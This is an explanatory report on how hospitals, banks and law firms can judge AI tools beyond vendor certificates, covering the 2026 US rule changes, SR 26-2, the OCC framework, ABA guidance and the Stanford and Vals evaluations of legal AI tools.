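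Since January 2025, developers of this software have had to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supply with it and give users 31 "source attributes" for the tool. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of these attributes: intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation.

A new rule, HTI-5, removes both duties. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, along with the source attributes, which the agency calls the AI "model card". The final rule drops only 14 criteria, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but it still removes the model card. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. Until then, the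 hospital can open the source attributes for its sepsis alert, and it should save copies for every predictive tool it uses.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee AI tools.

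The commenters have the better argument. A purchasing committee has plenty of use for a list of 31 attributes, even if a busy doctor has little. ONC's appeal to the other rules is also weak. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review, and the nondiscrimination rule is about unequal treatment, so an alert that was equally bad for every group could comply with it. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, and the cards account for only part of that.

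Developers may keep publishing the information voluntarily. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the industry group whose laboratory network collapsed, offers a model card template that includes similar information, such as intended use, performance and known limits. The vendor fills it in, so a completed card is a self-declaration. Still, a blank external validation field would have been a useful warning to hospitals that switched on the sepsis model.

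### Certificates that hospitals and their suppliers hold

The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating safety and performance
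- transparency, education and training

A hospital doesn't need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation to apply for the certification. The certification doesn't validate individual products and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, doesn't assess whether a hospital's uses of AI are appropriate.

Hackensack Meridian Health, a large hospital network in New Jersey, was the first to earn it, in July. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) relays an account of the survey from Joel Klein, the network's chief digital officer. The surveyor picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it: the long, heavily negotiated contract with the vendor, a major corporate partner; the data used to evaluate the tool; the steps taken to introduce it; and the network's ranking of the risks.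 The surveyor then asked staff how they really used the tool, including whether they followed it slavishly or didn't know it existed. One emergency nurse described treating its output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

The method is sensible, although Klein has an interest in praising a survey that his network passed. The surveyor chooses the tool, so the hospital can't just prepare one to show, and interviews can reveal an alert that everybody ignores. The weakness is coverage. If a hospital has 100 tools and never evaluated ten of them, a surveyor who traces three at random has only about a 27% chance of picking at least one of the ten. The surveyor also doesn't decide whether a sepsis alert with a score of 0.63 is good enough, only whether the hospital has evaluation data and a process for acting on it.

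Hackensack Meridian Health tells patients that the certification signals safeguards, monitoring and accountability, which is fair. It also says patients can ask their care team how AI may support their care. Patients who want to know about a particular tool will learn more by asking than from the certificate.

CHAI wrote playbooks that hospitals can use to prepare for the certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* says more than 100 healthcare organisations contributed to them. The playbooks cover eight elements, including an AI policy, risk assessments and the management of outside suppliers. CHAI expects each hospital to adapt the controls to its own circumstances, so two certified hospitals may have quite different rules for when to test a tool.

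Vendors may instead offer accreditation from URAC, an older accreditor of health companies, which has separate modules for organisations that use AI and those that develop it. The first three organisations to earn the accreditation were Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). None of them is a hospital, and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy, earned it only as a user. Hospitals should check that a vendor's accreditation is for the developer module, since a company can manage its own staff's use of chatbots well and still sell a poor product.

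The process can lead to improvements. RediMinds, for example, wrote formal policies on employees' use of unapproved AI tools and restricted what they could enter into public chatbots. In Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, URAC's chief executive describes accreditation as a "gold star". But buyers should rely on the small print of URAC's *Where innovation meets accountability in health care AI*, which says that accreditation does not certify "AI system safety/effectiveness".

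### Which hospitals test predictive tools

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best survey evidence, using 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that made their record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data, so about a quarter of all the hospitals were using models without having tested their accuracy this way.

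A later federal survey, ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), is more encouraging. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% checked it after introducing it. The rise in accuracy checks from 61% to 82% in a year is surprisingly large, and differences in what hospitals counted as an evaluation may explain some of it. A hospital that tested only one model out of ten could truthfully answer yes. Independent hospitals, which Nong's team had found less likely to test their models, were also less likely to use predictive AI (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems).

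Many in the sector don't feel equipped for this work. In June 2026 federal health officials said the sector wanted the government's help in evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later their department finalised the rule that removes the model cards.

Even a hospital without a data team can ask a vendor three questions from Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. How did the vendor test the tool for its intended use? How did it check for relevant biases? Will it tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents this hospital's patients? A vendor that agrees to the third takes on much of the work that small hospitals can't afford, although the hospital should choose the sample itself. The guidance also suggests checking tools more often if they drive clinical decisions than if they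 help with paperwork, and reporting AI-related incidents confidentially to an independent body so that other hospitals learn about faults.

Hospitals also need a record of what happens to each alert after launch. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors screen requests for treatment. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. This may partly be the system working as intended, with easy cases going through automatically and people handling the doubtful ones, but nobody could have examined whether it was without a record of both decisions.

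A log of overrides would show how often nurses dismissed a sepsis alert and whether they were right to, but it would miss the cases in which no alert appeared, which at Michigan were two-thirds of all sepsis cases. To find those, the hospital has to list the patients who turned out to have sepsis and count how many the model flagged before a doctor had ordered antibiotics.

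## Banks: vendor models and supervisory guidance

A bank that buys AI must satisfy government examiners, who can ask how it knows the product works. The vendor's certificate has never been a full answer. *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) sets out the principle that a bank using an outside company must operate as safely and lawfully as if its own staff did the work. The guidance comes from the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the FDIC, which is the federal deposit insurer; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

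A US lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give the main reasons, even if the score came from a vendor's secret formula.

Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets buys two AI products. One is a credit-scoring model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a personal loan. The other is a customer-service agent built on a general-purpose language model. It answers questions about fees and disputed payments and can freeze a lost card. Both vendors supply a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the bank has to check the two products in very different ways.

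### The model risk guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had shaped how American banks validate models. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which includes a credit score but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

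The guidance describes validation and monitoring under three headings:

- **Conceptual soundness** is about whether the design makes sense. For the credit model, a validator would look at the choice of variables, the assumptions and the borrowers whose records the vendor used. If the workings are hard to follow, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the score.
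- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened. One form is back-testing, which means running the model on past cases whose results the bank already knows.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as customers, products and the economy change.

All of this work needs "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. A validator whose objections the head of lending can ignore doesn't provide it. An outside certification auditor may have the expertise and independence, but can't make the bank lower its credit limits or drop the model.

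In the section on vendor products, the agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still expect the bank to have the product validated, by its own staff or by outsiders. They also expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and document any changes it makes to suit its own business. This is reasonable, because a bank can test a model on old loan applications without seeing the formula.

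An outside validator's report can count as validation if the bank oversees the work. SR 26-2 does not mention certificates. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be a poor substitute for validation because the auditor doesn't compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

SR 11-7 was firmer than SR 26-2. It told banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had developed their products, and to review every model at least once a year. SR 26-2 describes "sound practice" and leaves the timing of reviews to each bank. This weakens a validator's argument to a reluctant vendor that regulators expect the evidence.

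### Where the guidance stops

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" caused by poor model risk management. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that two of the three agencies then defined that phrase in a final rule on 27 August and raised the threshold for acting on such practices.

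The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers smaller banks only if they have unusual exposure to model risk, for instance because they use many complex models. An $800 million community bank that bought the same credit model would normally be outside it. A bank that size hardly needs a validation department, but a badly calibrated score would harm its borrowers as much as a larger bank's.

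The third limit is that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank has to determine the controls for these systems through its general risk management. The guidance therefore covers the credit model but not the service agent, even though the agent is harder to test.

An opinion article in American Banker calls it sensible to stop applying the old framework rigidly to language models, but criticises the agencies for not replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how the bank tests these systems and who challenges the results. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being issued as guidance. Banks therefore have some reason to treat a document labelled "guidance" as more than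 advice.

### What examiners use for generative AI

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the government now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, so the term includes a chatbot that answers questions about overdraft fees.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks don't have to use it to assess themselves. They would still be wise to read it because it shows what an examiner may ask about.

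It has sixteen components. Under the risk component, a bank may classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much power the system has to act and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The service agent would therefore need stricter controls if the vendor gave it the power to issue refunds.

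The components on vendors, testing, independent challenge and documentation belong to a group called "assurance", which is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. A vendor's certificate could be part of that evidence, but the group also includes the bank's own testing and audit, so offering an examiner only the certificate would be risky.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises more of the detail. How much a bank tests, how often and how independently may depend on how much is at stake. Validation may also need adapting when a system gives different answers to the same question, or when an outside company updates it continuously. Both are true of the service agent. A light test may be enough if the agent only gives out branch opening hours, but if it can freeze cards, the bank should have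 it tested by someone who neither built nor chose it.

The 2023 third-party guidance addresses outside reports most directly. It covers suppliers of every kind and banks of every size. A bank may consider SOC reports and certificates of conformity with recognised standards. It may also consider whether their scope and results are relevant to the work the vendor will do, or suggest that the vendor or its contractors need closer scrutiny. This is much the same as checking the first of the five statements that lead from a certificate to safe use.

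On 11 September the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 text still applies. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated activities. They could draw on consortia, standard-setting organisations and the findings of consultants, auditors or law firms. A young company that doesn't allow site visits could be acceptable if other factors made up for it. But the proposal drops the 2023 lists of what to consider in contracts and monitoring, so banks would have less help in judging the outside assurance they would be freer to use.

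In September, state supervisors published their own AI playbook through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. States supervise about 79% of American banks, and the playbook lists questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). It covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026), so it applies to service agents at many community banks. SR 26-2 leaves those agents out, both because they use generative AI and because they are at community banks.

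A vendor's certificate may be a useful supporting document in a state examination, but it won't help a bank answer where it is using AI, a question that PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) tells banks to expect. A vendor may have added an AI feature to software the bank bought years ago, so the bank needs its own list of products, uses and responsible staff.

### Back-testing the credit model

The bank can check the credit model against its own history. It takes 10,000 personal loans that it made three years ago, gives the model only what the bank knew about each borrower at the time, and compares the predicted defaults with the actual ones. The results might look like this:

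| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 43 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 128 |
| High | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 236 |

The model ranks borrowers correctly by risk, and its predictions for the first two bands are close enough, but its 8% prediction for the high-risk band is clearly too low. If the true rate were 8%, chance would rarely produce more than about 185 defaults among 2,000 independent loans. At a loss of $6,000 each, the 76 unexpected defaults would cost the bank $456,000. The bank could raise the model's estimates for that band, lend less there or reject the model.

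The test has some weaknesses. One factory closure can put many borrowers in trouble, so defaults aren't fully independent. The bank should therefore repeat the test with loans from another year. The vendor may also have used some of the same borrowers' credit records to build the model, so loans made after the vendor's data ends are a fairer test.

The hardest problem is that the bank knows only how the people it lent to repaid. If its old rules rejected everyone who had been in a job for less than a year, it has no repayment records for them, and the back-test can't show whether the new model is right to approve some of them. Credit-bureau records of how they repaid other lenders can help. Otherwise the bank can make a small number of these loans and wait to see whether they are repaid.

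### Why the service agent is different

The bank has plenty of old customer-service conversations, but it can't back-test the agent on them. In an old transcript, the customer's second message replies to what a human employee said. If the agent answers the first message differently, the rest of the transcript no longer shows what the customer would have said. Most questions also have many acceptable answers, and usually no later event proves an answer right or wrong in the way a default does for a loan. A customer who hears the wrong deadline for disputing a payment may lose the money and never complain.

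The bank has to build its evidence in other ways. It can take the opening questions from old conversations and have employees, or another language model, play the customer from there. It can have the agent draft replies that customers don't see while people answer them, although this tests only one reply at a time. It can also limit what the agent can do, for example by letting it freeze a card but not move money, so that it could inconvenience a customer but not empty an account.

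Random reviews can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the agent handles a million conversations a year and gives the wrong dispute deadline in one out of every 10,000, which affects 100 customers. If staff review 500 random conversations a month, they have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of these errors in a year. But if 20,000 of the conversations concern disputed payments, and staff review 500 of those each month instead, they should find two or three errors a month. Targeting reviews this way is a practical way to follow the OCC framework's suggestion, as summarized by Morrison Foerster, to monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

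### What the vendors' certificates add

Once the bank has back-tested the credit model on old loans, a certificate adds almost no information about the model's accuracy. If the two seem to conflict, the bank should rely on the back-test. The vendor's documents are still useful for things the back-test doesn't cover, such as whether the vendor protects applicants' data and has a procedure for approving model changes.

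A certificate can add more for the service agent, if it is based on tests of the product. Few banks could run the thousands of attacks used in AIUC-1's testing. A recent result for the version the bank uses, with the same tools switched on, would be decent evidence that a stranger can't easily get the agent to reveal someone else's balance. It would not show whether the agent gives correct answers about this bank's fees or dispute deadlines, and neither would the model developer's safety report or the government's unpublished pre-release tests.

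| | Credit-scoring model | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A probability of default | Open-ended answers and some actions |
| Later outcome to compare | The customer repays or defaults | Usually none |
| Main test by the bank | Back-test on past loans | Simulated conversations, silent drafting and review of real ones |
| Covered by SR 26-2 | Yes, mainly at larger banks | No |
| What certificates add | Evidence about data protection and change procedures | The same, plus evidence about resistance to attack if someone tested the agent |
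| What only the bank can find out | Accuracy on its own borrowers | Accuracy on its own fees, rules and customers |

### A proposed certificate for bank vendors

Small banks have asked for an accreditation process for outside AI agents, which would suit their needs better. Independent Banker, a magazine for community banks, quotes one such call, which argues that these agents may one day move customers' money and that "the industry has not caught up with this from a risk standpoint".

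The FDIC has been working with trade groups on a broader scheme. The draft term sheet, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), describes a voluntary body that would write standards for bank vendors. Independent assessors would examine a vendor or one of its products, which could be an AI model, and a linked programme would issue the certificate. Each certificate should state its scope, standard, assessment date, renewal cycle and limitations, most of what a buyer needs to record about any certificate. In an emergency, federal agencies might be able to suspend a certificate immediately.

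The draft goes further than existing guidance on reliance. Examiners would accept the certificate as due diligence when a bank takes on a vendor, and would not act against the bank for that decision. The draft also states that the certificate is not a "safe harbor", which is consistent because the protection covers only the decision to start using the product. If the certified service agent later gave customers wrong deadlines, the bank would still be responsible for failing to notice.

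This division seems fair in principle, but a small bank that knows examiners will accept the certificate has less reason to test the agent on its own fee schedule before launch, even though the draft leaves that analysis to the bank. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, similarly argues that the FDIC's certification plan is valuable but can't account for the specific risks of two companies working together.

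Much is undecided, including who will pay and how independent the assessors must be. Under the draft, assessment costs are expected to be spread across a vendor's client banks, which suggests that the vendor would pay first and recover the money through its prices. If so, the scheme would have the same conflict of interest as most other certificates unless someone other than the vendor chose the assessor. *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), by the law firm Clark Hill, also raises the question of whether a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice, as SOC 2 reports nearly have.

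In late November the American Fintech Council (2026), an industry group, announced that it was a founding member of a new Third Party Assessment and Standards Council. Compliance Week's *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (2026) describes an aim similar to the FDIC's. A vendor that mentions the new council's standards this winter should still explain how they relate to the FDIC's plan and whether any examiner has agreed to accept them.

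### Weak bargaining power and suppliers' suppliers

Advising a community bank to demand more evidence does little good if the vendor can refuse. Many small banks depend on a core provider, a company that runs their central account-keeping software, and switching is slow and expensive. The OCC has acknowledged that mergers among core providers and other essential suppliers, including suppliers of AI, can leave community banks with less negotiating power and burdensome contracts. Regulators also said in September that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

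*New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey that found only 58% of community and midsize banks have the right to audit their IT provider. Many banks can't say what software their provider runs.

A bank has even less influence over its vendors' suppliers. Several of its vendors may build on the same language model, so one bad update could affect its customer service, fraud alerts and complaint handling in the same week. SR 26-2 describes such shared dependencies as a source of risk across a bank's models, but it doesn't cover language models.

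Banks want the government to put more pressure on vendors. The American Bankers Association has asked regulators to examine more service providers and support common due diligence standards, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) cites the Bank Service Company Act, which already lets federal agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Ni's *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (2026) reports that executives at small banks also want regulatory standards to deal with the added risk from AI vendors.

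This would suit the banks, since it moves work and cost to somebody else, but they are right about the practical point. A federal examination team can insist on seeing a core provider's records, while hundreds of small customers asking separately may each get only the same marketing material. The examination results are normally confidential, however, so a bank choosing between vendors couldn't treat them as a public certificate.

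### The case for stricter supervision

*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (Reuters, June 2026) reported that supervisors were pressing banks about data access, governance and vendors. But in the same year, federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, raised the threshold for acting against unsafe practices, and proposed shorter third-party guidance that focuses on material financial risk and breaches of law.

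There is a reasonable argument against long lists of supervisory expectations. They can turn into box-ticking, and a small bank that spends its time on vendor questionnaires has less time to test products. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

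The service agent is a hard case for this approach. If it gives 100 customers the wrong deadline and each loses $300, the $30,000 total is too small to threaten the finances of a $40 billion bank. The errors may still violate consumer law, but someone has to discover them first. A short binding rule would help. It would require banks to keep a list of every AI product that deals with customers or makes decisions about them, and to record how they tested each one. Most of the work would be testing that a careful bank should do anyway.

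British and EU rules are stricter in some respects. The model risk principles of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. They cover models with qualitative outputs and don't exclude generative AI, so the service agent could fall under them. They also say a bank should hold bought models to the same validation standards as its own. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has been binding since January 2025. It lets a bank use a technology supplier's certificates and audit reports, but for critical or important functions the bank may not rely on them alone over time. In both Britain and the EU, authorities can directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. In October the EU's banking regulator added guidelines for large banks on what to do if an important supplier fails, according to *EU banking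 regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (Hodge, 2026). But the EU's supplier rules are mostly about outages and security, so they will give a lender little help in judging a credit score before the AI Act's duties for such systems begin in December 2027.

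## Law firms: security certificates and the duty to verify

Unlike banks, law firms have no outside examiner who asks how they tested their AI research tools, so the first outsider to check a tool's work may be a judge reading a brief. As of December 2026, no bar association or court appears to certify legal AI products for accuracy.

Some lawyers in British Columbia want their Law Society to certify AI and other tools as safe to use. Mach reported in *Lawyers ask BC Law Society to create certified, ‘safe’ to use list* (2026) that a resolution for the society's annual meeting on 8 July asked for a certified list. The society would first have to decide what "safe" means. It could check fairly easily whether a tool keeps client documents secret. To check whether the tool's answers are right, the society would have to test it on British Columbia law and repeat the test after updates. An approved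 list means little if accuracy hardly counts towards approval, as Ontario's list of AI scribes shows.

US federal courts rely on the lawyer's own certification. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

### What vendors show instead

Suppose a firm of 30 lawyers wants to buy an AI research assistant. The vendor will typically offer a SOC 2 report and perhaps an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate. The firm has good reason to want them, because its lawyers will type in the facts of clients' disputes and upload unsigned contracts. A SOC 2 report that covers confidentiality and has few exceptions is decent evidence that strangers and other customers can't read those documents.

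An AI assistant could invent a case in every answer and still get a clean security report, as long as it kept the client's documents secure. The report may not settle confidentiality either, because the firm also needs to know whether the vendor or the model developer trains on what its lawyers type. The firm will usually find this in the contract.

Some vendors also advertise benchmark scores. Alexi (2025), a legal research company, announced that an independent benchmark "validates" its performance. A legal research score is much closer to what a law firm needs than a security report is, but its value depends on who took part in the benchmark and who dropped out.

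### How much checking the rules require

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. ABA opinions are advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the ABA's model rules. A vendor's documents help with some of these duties more than others.

| Duty | What the lawyer must do | What a vendor's documents can add |
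|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand what the particular tool can and can't do | A benchmark result, if it is for the current version |
| Confidentiality | Find out who can see client information, and get the client's informed consent before entering it into a tool that learns from its inputs | A SOC 2 report or security certificate, read with the contract |
| Supervision | Set clear policies on AI and train the people who use it | Very little |
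| Honesty to the court | Review AI output, including citations, and correct errors before filing | Nothing |

Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, comparing its summaries with the contracts, and found the summaries accurate. The opinion adds that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to trust it.

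The opinion doesn't say how many contracts are enough to check. Suppose the lawyer has 2,000 contracts, checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of the summaries, or 120, could still be wrong. Checking 300 and finding no mistakes would lower that to 1%, or 20. Even 20 may be too many if a single missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

This concession depends on the lawyer's own testing and experience, so a vendor's certificate would not be enough. It also doesn't cover court filings, where the lawyer must review the analysis and citations however good the tool is.

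Guidance from state bars and courts is even stricter. Florida's Opinion 24-1, issued six months before the ABA's, requires lawyers to verify all research that generative AI performs. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has a separate guideline on diligence and verification. Katz (2026) writes in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that one aim is to ensure that humans make legal decisions. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, a New York City Bar committee also concluded that AI can't replace professional judgement and called for national rules.

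Some judges also require a signed statement. Law360's *Judges’ AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes the policy that José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, adopted in May 2025. Lawyers must identify the AI-generated parts of a document, name the tools they used and certify that they have checked every citation. The requirement is the same whether they used an expensive, well-tested tool or a free chatbot.

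In England, the High Court took the same line in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before using those results in their work. The court made no exception for tested tools. In a second case heard at the same time, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research, so the duty to check applies even when someone else used the AI.

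These duties are hardest on small firms. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, calls the guidance generally sound but complains that it assumes staff most practices don't have. A large firm can give vendor checks to its security team and the policy to its general counsel, while a solo lawyer has to do both. A SOC 2 report saves that lawyer work on confidentiality, since few solo lawyers could inspect a vendor's servers, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking citations.

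### The Stanford study

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Stanford, is the best-known independent test of legal research tools. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and then gives them to a language model to write the answer. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

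The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy were about law that had changed or differed between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

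The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or facts wrong, or if it cited a source that didn't support what it said. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no authority for its main points. One of three researchers graded each answer by hand. A fourth, who hadn't seen the grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

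| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval did help. Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate is less impressive than it looks, because the tool so often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of the complete answers it did give contained a hallucination (17 out of 37).

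Few of the errors were invented cases, the kind that make the news. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI returned a real case by a different judge when asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The link worked, so the citation met LexisNexis's own narrow definition of "hallucination-free". A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

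Checking every citation isn't always enough either. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but left the sentences in place. A lawyer therefore also has to look for statements with no citation, which may be the most likely to be wrong.

### The dispute over the Stanford results

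The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's tool. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only how-to guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that it had never intended that product for research into cases and statutes. The criticism was fair, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the team had asked for the right product three times without getting it.

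Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to its Westlaw tool, which hallucinated almost twice as often as the product the company had called unsuitable. The company replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), those tests used hundreds of real research questions, two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

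Both figures could be accurate. Stanford chose hard questions, and Magesh and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Thomson Reuters said its 90% reflected how customers use the product. It may also have counted as accurate some answers that Stanford would have marked wrong, such as one that stated the law correctly but cited the wrong case. A buyer can't tell whether it did without seeing its questions and grading rules. Stanford's method is public, so its figure deserves more weight as evidence about hard questions. Even at 90%, a firm that asked the tool 20 questions a day would get about two inaccurate answers daily, and Thomson Reuters advised customers not to replace thorough research with the tool.

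LexisNexis was happier with the study and promoted the first version as a win over its rival. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* said that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rival's rate. The comparison was correct, but the rival product was the one built for how-to guides, and about one in six of Lexis+ AI's own answers contained a hallucination.

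### The Vals reports and where performance stands

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has published two comparisons of legal AI tools with lawyers. The first, the *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025, covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and editing contracts, using sample questions and documents from law firms. It tested Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Vecflow's Oliver. Lexis+ AI withdrew from every task. Lawyers beat the tools at editing contracts and researching company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, though only Oliver had agreed to try the filings research.

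The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* of October 2025, is more relevant to the firm's purchase because it tested legal research. Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT answered 200 questions about US law, and all four outscored lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the AI products scored within four points of each other on average and that ChatGPT did almost as well as the specialist tools. A firm paying extra for a specialist tool should therefore ask what it gets for the money. Better protection of client documents may justify the extra cost.

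The largest vendors are missing from this comparison. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. That may be true, but when vendors can withdraw before publication, the worst results will tend to go unpublished. The scores are therefore evidence about the products that stayed in, not about legal AI in general.

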